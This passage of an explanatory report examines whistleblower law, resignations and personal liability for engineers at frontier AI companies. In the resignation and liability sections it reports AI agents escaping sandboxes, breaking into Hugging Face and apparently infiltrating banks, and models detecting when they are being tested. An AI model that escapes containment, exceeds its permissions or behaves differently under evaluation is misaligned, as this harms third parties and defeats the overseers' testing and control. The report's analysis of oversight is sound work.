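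In both states she would still have to argue over whether her concern was "specific". A memo about a sandbox that failed twice last month would probably qualify, but a belief that the whole field is heading for disaster probably would not.

### Europe

The EU whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it lists, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, and it also forbids retaliation against their colleagues and relatives. Each member state writes the directive into its own law, so details such as fines vary.

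An engineer in Paris who thinks a training run is legal may still have a breach to report if she reasonably believes that her company is ignoring a systemic risk. The EU whistleblower directive defines a breach broadly enough to include acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, and the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful general-purpose models, including risks from development. The company could answer that the AI Act doesn't cover a model it never offers in Europe, or that it assessed the risk and disagrees with her.

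The directive also protects people who go public if they reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months, or if they have good reason to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. This protection comes closest to what the "Right to Warn" letter called for. California and New York have no equivalent for people who go public about a danger that breaks no law, and the federal bill would not add one.

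British law covers DeepMind's London staff. Since 1999 it has protected workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered" and that reporting it is in the public interest. They don't have to identify an illegal act, and a contract cannot stop them from making a protected report. In 2004 an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in the same statute as more probable than not, which seems to rule out protection for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She could argue that a one-in-ten chance of death already endangers people, just as a driver on the wrong side of the road endangers others before hitting anyone.

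### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. Members of the House introduced a companion bill the same day, according to AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*.

The bill would protect the engineer regardless of her role. Because it covers reports of a failure to "respond appropriately" to a substantial and specific danger, it would help her to tell her managers first and keep a record of their replies. She could take her report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, but the bill doesn't mention the press. If her employer punished her, she could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and after 180 days without a final decision she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. No contract could waive these rights, and her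 employer could not force her into private arbitration first.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September. This procedure skips the usual stages, but a single objection can block it. Senators from both parties blocked several other bills that way in the same week, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November, and Congress had not finished the defence bill by the start of December. If neither measure becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again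 in the next one.

### Could Washington remove the state protections?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider onerous (Lau, Tolentino et al., *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Such an order can start lawsuits or threaten a state's funding, but it can't repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption.

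A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have suspended for three years state laws on how developers build AI models. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft included its own whistleblower protections. In July the two representatives introduced the draft's rules on catastrophic risk as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by December Trahan was rewriting that bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

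New York's general whistleblower law would probably survive even the June draft, because it applies to every industry and does not regulate how companies build models. It is harder to predict whether SB 53's section on employees would survive. Even if it did, it would protect staff less if Congress removed the company duties in the rest of SB 53, because they could no longer report breaches of those duties. The engineer in California relies mostly on those duties, so she would lose more than a member of the safety team.

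### Secrets, shares and visas

A report about a training run may include trade secrets, such as a model's design. Since 2016 federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. An engineer worried about a legal run therefore lacks protection here too. She can reduce the risk by describing the danger without revealing the design, and by not copying files, since the federal bill would protect only "lawful" acts. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 over their handling of information suggests that an employer can easily treat a conversation about safety as a breach of confidentiality.

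Shares can matter more than salary. An employee who loses her job usually loses her unvested shares. Staff at a private company can generally sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so it can also punish a critic by excluding her. Back pay may not make up for these losses. If an employee earning $400,000 a year finds a similar job after three months, she has lost $100,000 in pay, which the federal bill would double to $200,000. If she also lost $2 million in unvested shares, she would have to claim them separately as damages and persuade a court that she would have stayed long enough to earn them.

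An engineer on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. A court order reinstating her two years later may come too late to help. The early court orders available under SB 53 are more useful to her, if the law covers her.

### What employers object to

An employer can reasonably worry that reports will expose its secrets. Government offices leak and get hacked, and a frontier model's design would be valuable to rivals and foreign governments. Most of these laws address this by limiting who may receive a report. Officials could also examine the most sensitive material at the company instead of taking copies.

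Employers can also object that "danger" is too vague in a field where experts disagree so widely about the risk. In Grace Pierce's case, the New Jersey court worried that one person's conscience could halt research, but that concern applies less to reports than to refusals to work on a project. An engineer who writes to the Attorney General doesn't stop the training run, and her employer can still disagree with her even if the law forbids it to punish her.

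Strong protection can also help people who don't deserve it. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a safety report first, and her employer would then have to meet the high standard of proof that SB 53 sets. SB 53 lets companies discipline staff for unrelated conduct even while a temporary court order is in force. But a company with poor records could still lose a case it should win, and some managers would keep a bad employee to avoid a lawsuit.

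Finally, employers would rather hear about a danger before the government does, since they can usually fix it faster. New York addresses this objection by normally requiring employees to try to notify their employer first. California lets covered employees go straight to the Attorney General, which is safer for them if their managers are the problem but gives the company less chance to fix the danger.

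## Resigning over safety, or staying

An engineer can resign if she can't persuade her managers and doesn't trust the law to protect her for reporting them. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project under orders to keep his reasons secret. Researchers who leave AI companies today often publish their reasons, and colleagues who share their fears but have decided to stay sometimes reply publicly.

### Why some leave

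The simplest reason to leave is to stop helping. According to The Next Web's summary of his argument, Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, thought his colleagues saw the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He did not think this justified carrying on. In his resignation thread on X, much of it translated in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he called joining the race an extremely risky gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, its staff chat system. He added that anyone who wants to rush a solution to alignment should first be extraordinarily sure that no better path exists. Coxon wants the companies to prove that racing is necessary, whereas the engineers on the night before Challenger's launch had to prove that flying was dangerous.

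People who leave one AI company for another still help develop AI. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and started the company in 2021, and *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's chief rival. According to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but concluded that it was in the same race. Such moves may put talented people under more careful managers, but they don't reduce the number of competitors, and the founders' move added one.

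Leaving also makes it easier to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. Resignation isn't always necessary, since Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks have since spoken just as bluntly while working at Anthropic. But Tomek Korbak praised OpenAI for letting him criticise it, and OpenAI dismissed him. Former employees are safer because they no longer depend on their employer's tolerance, although their confidentiality agreements still bind them and their knowledge of unreleased models soon goes out of date.

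Resigning can show that a warning is sincere, because the person gives something up. Anthropic's staff have to work there for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Someone who signs a letter that the chief executive has also signed gives up much less. Outsiders can still misread a resignation, since people leave jobs for many reasons. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* remarks that these announcements are often advertisements for the person leaving or for the start-up they are about to join.

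### Why others stay

Hubinger thought Coxon was right about the danger but stayed. The Next Web presents the two men as judging the same argument about competitors in opposite ways. But Coxon worked on pre-training and Hubinger works on safety, so someone could consistently think that Coxon was right to leave and Hubinger was right to stay.

The main argument for staying is that insiders can influence decisions, because they hear about plans before they are final and can object while the plans are still easy to change. Staff do sometimes win. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such case, drawing on internal Slack messages. But that took a group of employees, and one person's influence is much harder to detect, even for that person.

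James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House in the 1960s, described an "effectiveness trap" in his 1968 essay *How Could Vietnam Happen?* Officials who doubted the Vietnam War kept quiet about one decision after another to preserve their influence over the next. Thomson also thought the government had tamed its best-known internal critic, George Ball, by treating him as the official devil's advocate, which let Ball feel he had done his duty and his colleagues feel they had heard the other side. A safety team can end up in the same position if managers always listen to it but never change a launch date.

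Another argument for staying is that safety work may go undone if the people doing it leave. When Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, the company disbanded their team. The example supports the argument only in part, because Leike complained that the team had already been struggling to get enough computing power, and he soon resumed similar research at Anthropic.

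People who stay also fear that careful colleagues will leave and careless ones will remain. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of critics who might have improved it. Suppose a team of 20 votes on whether to run risky tests, and 11 members usually object. Five of the 11 resign in protest. If only one of their five replacements would object, the team has seven objectors and the tests go ahead.

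The departure of the 11 is a serious loss if they had been winning their votes. If managers had been overruling them, the company loses little except the reassurance it got from employing them. This concern also applies less to a pre-training team, which rarely votes on safety and whose most worried members may be doing excellent work on something they think is dangerous.

Hirschman also argued that criticism carries more weight when the critic might leave. In a conversation at Stanford in November 2026, reported in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon claimed that AI companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to keep their employees from leaving en masse. If he is right, the threat of resignations already affects at least what executives say, and only people who still work there can make that threat.

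### Departures before September 2026

Leike said he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because its safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He asked his colleagues to treat what they were building with the seriousness it deserved and said he was counting on them, but he did not ask them to resign too.

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced in January 2025 that he had left late the previous year. He was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and thought no lab had solved alignment. He argued that even a company that wanted to be responsible could not stop others from cutting corners to catch up, and he asked companies to be candid about the regulation needed to end the race. He went on to write about AI safety independently.

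Two departures in the same week of February 2026 attracted similar headlines but had different causes. Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his resignation letter, much of which appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he warned that the world was in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from several connected crises. He said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic and hoped to study poetry. He also said staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he named no decision he objected to. In a later note, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he said he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to read the letter.

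Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over adverts, which the company had just begun testing in ChatGPT. In the *New York Times* she argued that people confide their medical fears and personal troubles to chatbots, and that a business selling adverts around those conversations would be tempted to manipulate its users. She wanted OpenAI to find other ways of paying for wide access and to set up independent oversight of how it used people's data.

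According to Landymore, Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had earlier left OpenAI after accusing it in an internal message of turning his team into a propaganda arm. Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon. Hitzig, Cunningham and Liguori may all have had good reasons, but their departures are not evidence that insiders expect extinction, and Sharma's is weak evidence. Leike, Adler and Coxon belong together because all three objected to how companies were handling AI that might escape human control.

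### Coxon's thread

Coxon, then 27, posted his thread on 8 September 2026, after three years of pre-training research at the two companies. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He said he had heard executives and leading researchers express fear in private while choosing their words carefully in public. He also said he was leaving the industry.

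He called it irresponsible to take part in the race at all, but he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he expected that it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that models now detect when people are testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring. Four months is a short time to judge a company, so his account of the mood there deserves more weight than his forecast of what its managers will do.

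He ended the thread by asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) treats this as a call to follow his lead, but researchers can call for different conditions without resigning, and Hubinger and Marks arguably did so the next day. Marks added that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour.

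Huamani reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Mills reports 115 million views by the following evening. X counts views, not people, so the audience was probably smaller, but very few warnings about AI have reached so many people. Coxon was one of the first people to leave Anthropic over AI risk, which made the story more novel than another resignation from OpenAI would have been.

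What happened next is easy to tell as a story in which one resignation changed the industry. The dates support only some of it:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Link to the thread |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Staff of AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* | None, since it came first |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for a coordinated slowdown and binding rules | None, since it came first |
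| 8 September | Coxon posts his thread | |
| 9 September | Hubinger and Marks agree with him and stay | Documented: they were replying to him |
| 9 September | Senator Bernie Sanders promises a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence | Partly documented: he was agreeing with Coxon, but had already called for regulation |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slower pace and promises to admit outside evaluators; Sam Altman soon backs him | Order in time only |
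| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with METR and three other assessors | Follows from Altman's promise, with no documented link to Coxon |

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic could not take the last two steps alone, but it committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this.

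Coxon plausibly influenced the timing, since two of Amodei's own team leaders had just told a very large audience that a departing colleague was right about the danger. But Amodei had other reasons to write. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier, his company's models and OpenAI's had broken out of their test environments that summer, and Pachocki had just taken a similar position at OpenAI. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan points out that they would have to disclose risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. The four-day gap isn't enough to separate these causes, though drafts of the essay or messages about it might be.

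The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) makes the bolder claim that the thread achieved what a decade of hearings had not, by bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. But the article also says Coxon's exit "reignited" a push for a federal law, so the push was already there. The break-in at Hugging Face had also given senators something more concrete to legislate about. Coxon himself wrote that the break-in had made agreements on pace among American companies more feasible. He was less hopeful about a global race, which he thought might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

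### The shares and the second thoughts

Coxon told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford, the political scientist Rob Reich asked why he had not given them up. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, and he agreed that it was "blood money". He added that he would donate it if he thought that would change anything.

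His candour is refreshing, but his last point seems inconsistent with his thread. He had asked researchers not to excuse their work on the grounds that the race would go on without them, and he then used much the same excuse for keeping his shares. Donating them could do some good even if it had no effect on OpenAI. The shares damage his credibility less than they might seem to, because a warning that frightened investors would cost him money. A sceptic who regards such warnings as advertising will think he stands to gain from them.

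Some people who stay have already pledged shares to charity. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* described a legally binding pledge to donate half of their shares, the most their employer would match, and expected to donate most of the rest. A pledge like this weakens the incentive to stay until more shares vest, but doesn't remove it.

Coxon also told Reich that he was not sure he had been right to leave. He thought he might have had more impact "by staying and doing safety research", and he didn't rule out going back. He hadn't been doing safety research at Anthropic, so he was comparing resignation with a transfer he had not made, rather than with the job he gave up.

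### David Robinson's proposal

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his essay. Robinson described his former colleagues as clever and well-meaning, but thought a company that "has thrived by trial and error" could not go on that way as its models became more capable. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its own agents from going rogue during tests. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning are meant to keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

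His reasons, as Constantin reports them, concern carelessness and do not depend on any estimate of the chance of extinction, so they are easier to check than Coxon's, and a regulator could act on them. The comparison with nuclear engineering is limited, though, because engineers understand how a reactor fails, while nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence. Safeguards borrowed from nuclear engineering would therefore do more to keep a model inside its sandbox than to make it safe outside.

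OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that week after the model failed its safety tests. That decision counts in OpenAI's favour, but it came before Robinson's essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused it.

### Questions for one person

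80,000 Hours advises that some jobs at frontier AI companies are worth taking and others are probably best avoided, so an engineer should look first at her own role. If she mainly makes models more capable and thinks they are too dangerous, influence is a poor reason to stay unless she can say how she uses it. Before resigning, she should ask for a transfer to safety or security, which would end most of her contribution to the danger and let her keep her access. A safety researcher should ask whether her work reduces the danger she fears or mostly helps the company reassure people.

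An engineer whose departure delays her company by a few hours will usually do more through her next job than by leaving. Leike had a research post to go to, Adler had things to write, and Robinson had a proposal. Coxon had a huge audience for a week, and two months later he told Reich that he was confused about the situation. Later leavers are unlikely to get an audience that size, so they should plan as if nobody will notice. Someone with a visa or a family to support may also need months to prepare, which is a reason to start early.

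A researcher who stays because she thinks she has more influence inside should judge that influence by its record. She could list the decisions in the past year that came out differently because she objected, and ask a colleague whether the list is fair. An empty list after one year may be bad luck, but if it is still empty after three, her belief in her influence is only a hope, and she may be in Thomson's trap.

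Finally, she should decide in advance what would make her leave. Few people get a signal as clear as Rotblat's. "I will leave if it gets too dangerous" won't work, because standards drift, as they did with Challenger's O-rings, and because there are nearly always more shares about to vest. A better condition is an event she couldn't fail to notice. She might decide to resign if the company skips a test that its published safety plan requires and doesn't correct this within a month of her written objection, or if by next June she still can't name one decision that she changed. She should write these conditions down and give a copy to a friend outside the company who has no shares in it and can ask her in June what she has decided.

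## When an engineer can be sued or prosecuted

Resigning doesn't free an engineer from legal responsibility for work she has already done. Someone she has harmed can sue her for compensation, and a prosecutor can charge her with a crime. Both are rare, because victims prefer to sue employers, who have more money, and prosecutors usually need evidence that the engineer lied.

### Who pays for a careless mistake

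If an engineer misconfigures a sandbox and an AI agent escapes and wipes a hospital's records, the hospital can sue her for negligence. In American and English law, it would have to show that she owed it a duty of care, that she took less care than a reasonable engineer would have, and that this caused the loss. The fact that she was doing her job is not a defense.

The hospital can also sue her employer, because employers are liable for harm that their staff negligently cause in the course of their work, even if no manager did anything wrong. The hospital may have a good case against both but will usually sue only the employer.

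If someone sues an engineer in California over her work, the state's Labor Code makes her employer cover what she loses by doing her job, including the cost of her defence. The employer must pay even if its instructions were illegal, unless she believed at the time that they were. She can't waive this protection. English law protects employees less. In 1957 the House of Lords let an employer's insurers recover from a lorry driver the compensation they had paid after he reversed into his own father at work. Insurers then agreed among themselves not to bring such claims against honest employees, so an engineer at DeepMind in London relies partly on that agreement for protection.

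An executive can be liable for harm that they personally directed or took part in, but not for a company's negligence just because of their title. Companies usually promise to cover their executives' costs and buy insurance to do so.

An engineer whose mistake did a billion dollars of damage would normally pay none of it. The threat of a lawsuit gives her company a reason to be careful, but it affects her only through her manager.

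### When carelessness becomes a crime

A company can pay an engineer's damages, but she has to serve any prison sentence herself. To convict her, prosecutors usually have to prove what she knew or intended.

| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | She wants the harm, or is practically certain of it | She lets the agent out so that it will attack the hospital |
| Recklessness | She knows of a serious, unjustified risk and ignores it | A colleague shows her the hole in the sandbox, and she starts the test anyway to meet a deadline |
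| Gross negligence | She misses a danger that any competent person would have seen, and her carelessness is extreme | She never checks whether the sandbox can reach the internet |
| Fraud | She deceives someone to gain money or property | She sells a customer a sandbox on the strength of a test she never ran |

Gross negligence is usually a crime only when someone dies. Computer crime laws generally apply only to people who broke into a system knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI's staff did not know until 20 July 2026 that their agents had broken into Hugging Face, so they would be very hard to convict of hacking. An employee who had found out earlier and let the agents carry on would be at much greater risk of conviction.

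If a researcher publicly estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe, the estimate is evidence that they knew of the risk, which is only one part of recklessness. Most crimes of recklessness also require that the harm has happened or is about to happen. In Arizona, for example, it is a crime to recklessly expose someone to a substantial risk of imminent death. That law does not fit the case of a model that might become dangerous in five years.

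### The engineers and managers who were punished

Volkswagen's diesel fraud produced the clearest convictions. James Liang, an engineer who helped design the software that detected emissions tests, pleaded guilty and cooperated with American prosecutors. In August 2017 a judge still sentenced him to 40 months in prison, more than the prosecutors had requested, partly to deter other engineers. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's environmental office in Michigan, lied to regulators to hide the software. He told the judge that he had followed a script his superiors had approved, and was sentenced to seven years. American prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial opened in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. He denies wrongdoing.

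Liang and Schmidt knew that they were deceiving the authorities. A conviction is much harder to get when that knowledge is in doubt, as it was in the case of Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, who dealt with the regulator over pilot training. In November 2016 he discovered in a simulator that the company's new flight-control software operated at low speeds, and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulator. Prosecutors charged him with fraud for not correcting what he had told the regulator. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after less than two hours. Boeing had already agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle its own criminal case, and prosecutors charged no executive.

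Scientists have been tried for reassuring the public about a risk. In March 2009, after months of tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila, six scientists and a senior civil protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, met to assess the danger. De Bernardinis told a television reporter that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people, some of whom had stayed indoors when they would normally have slept outside. In 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had assessed the risk superficially and calmed people down, not that they had failed to predict the earthquake, as headlines said. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced the sentence of De Bernardinis, who had made the false statement in public, to two years,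 suspended.

### The moral crumple zone

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over if the computer failed. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

Investigators also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer drove, and had cut the crew from two people to one. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager on the project, had emailed executives about poor training and frequent accidents. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally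 liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to three years' probation. None of the people who designed the car's software or reduced its crew faced charges.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like Vasquez's a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Vasquez deserved blame, since watching the road was her whole job. But Uber had given one person a boring task that people are known to do badly, and she was the only one convicted.

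The OpenAI staff on call who let the June evaluation continue could also be sued or prosecuted, because a record links them by name to the break-in. It is harder to find a single moment when someone decided that testing had to keep pace with the release schedule.

### Lawsuits against founders and chief executives

AI lawsuits that name individuals mostly name company leaders. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google and Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had been engineers at Google. Another mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that she had brought a similar suit against the same founders.

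In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida made a narrow ruling on the founders, who argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that the ordinary rules gave it none, and relied on an exception for shareholders who are a company's "alter ego". She would have to show that they dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the harm. She alleged that they had personally coded much of the language model and had set up the company to get round Google's safety rules. The judge thought this could conceivably be enough. She let Garcia gather evidence and allowed the founders to renew their objection after 90 days.

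The judge only postponed the question of whether the founders' personal involvement put them under the court's jurisdiction, but Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, presents this as a finding that it did. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so it is unknown whether Shazeer and De Freitas would have been liable. The alter-ego exception would not apply to an ordinary engineer, who doesn't control the company but may have written just as much code.

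Sam Altman is a defendant in at least two cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after allegedly discussing it with ChatGPT, sued him and OpenAI in 2025 for negligence and wrongful death, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast* (2025). Their complaint also lists as defendants ten unnamed employees, whom it describes as executives, managers and engineers who helped cut short the model's testing. This is one of the few lawsuits that include engineers among the defendants.

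In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had hidden serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*). A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Florida then asked for an order barring both defendants from developing models without independent guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Only someone in Altman's position could obey such an order, which is a good reason to seek it against him rather than his staff. Neither court seems to have decided whether he is personally liable.

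### After the agent intrusions

As of early December 2026, no public lawsuit or inquiry over the intrusions seems to have named an engineer. The first suit, filed by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. It names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

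LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The wording could cover an engineer who helped to build the system, in which case she would lose that defence. She could still argue that she had not foreseen the harm or that others were more at fault.

California's own suit, filed on 16 November, names the same two organisations and 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of the 80 or so incidents counted once, that would be about $200,000 per defendant, although the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The Los Angeles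 Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Rob Bonta, the attorney general, blamed an "internal culture" that put growth before safety. Blaming culture is reasonable in a suit meant to change how a company works, but it does not identify anyone who should have acted differently.

Two open criminal investigations also concern companies. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) reports that Florida began investigating OpenAI in April over a mass shooting whose suspect had allegedly used ChatGPT, and that OpenAI said ChatGPT was not responsible. In November Arizona's attorney general announced an investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies she would not name, over what she called the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents. NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible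 Rogue Agents* notes that such investigations do not always lead to charges. In the Uber case, also in Arizona, prosecutors charged Vasquez but not the company.

Federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room (Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*). The case is unrelated to the agents.

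Frontier AI laws also target companies. California's SB 53 reserves its $1 million fines for large developers, defined by revenue, so no employee could owe one. New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An engineer cannot be imprisoned under any of these laws for building a dangerous model, but general criminal law still applies to her, and lying to a federal investigator can bring up to five years in prison.

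### Should executives answer personally?

Some laws already hold executives responsible for problems they had the power to prevent. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. Under food law, prosecutors didn't have to prove that he meant any harm, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to. He was fined $250. This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because responsibility depends on authority rather than closeness to the accident.

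The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. A similar law for AI would make chief executives certify that their companies had run the tests they promised and disclosed the results. The certificate would come from the person who controls the schedule, unlike an engineer's seal on a set of drawings.

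Britain's senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, is broader. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure in their area. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved millions of customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that the system's supplier was ready. It did not fine the engineers who worked on the system.

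Politicians have also considered criminal penalties related to AI. Early drafts of SB 1047, a California bill, required developers to certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, but critics said the provision could send founders to prison for honest mistakes. The bill's sponsor removed it in August 2024, and the governor still vetoed the bill. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general called for criminal penalties on corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). These penalties would mostly be larger fines, since a corporation can't go to prison.

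One objection to liability is that nobody could pay for a catastrophe. If a court valued each life at $10 million, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, more than any company could pay, let alone an engineer with $5 million in shares. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk while they still exist. Certification rules can also be enforced before a catastrophe, because an executive who signs a false statement commits the offence that day, whether or not anything goes wrong.

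The objection that fear discourages people from writing things down is harder to answer. Prosecutors built much of their case against Forkner on a chat message. California based its count of more than 80 incidents on what OpenAI had told the state, so other companies may decide to look for fewer incidents. A frank memo from June could now become evidence, because state attorneys general have told OpenAI to keep everything relating to the Hugging Face intrusion (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)).

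An engineer's written warning is usually the best proof that she was not reckless, but it is also evidence against a manager who received it and did nothing. Managers may therefore discourage written warnings, and a rule that punished only people who knew about a danger would reward them for staying ignorant. A duty to take reasonable steps avoids this problem because failing to ask about dangers is itself a breach. Lawmakers could also stop prosecutors from using an honest safety report against the person who wrote it, much as American aviation rules protect pilots who file confidential reports.

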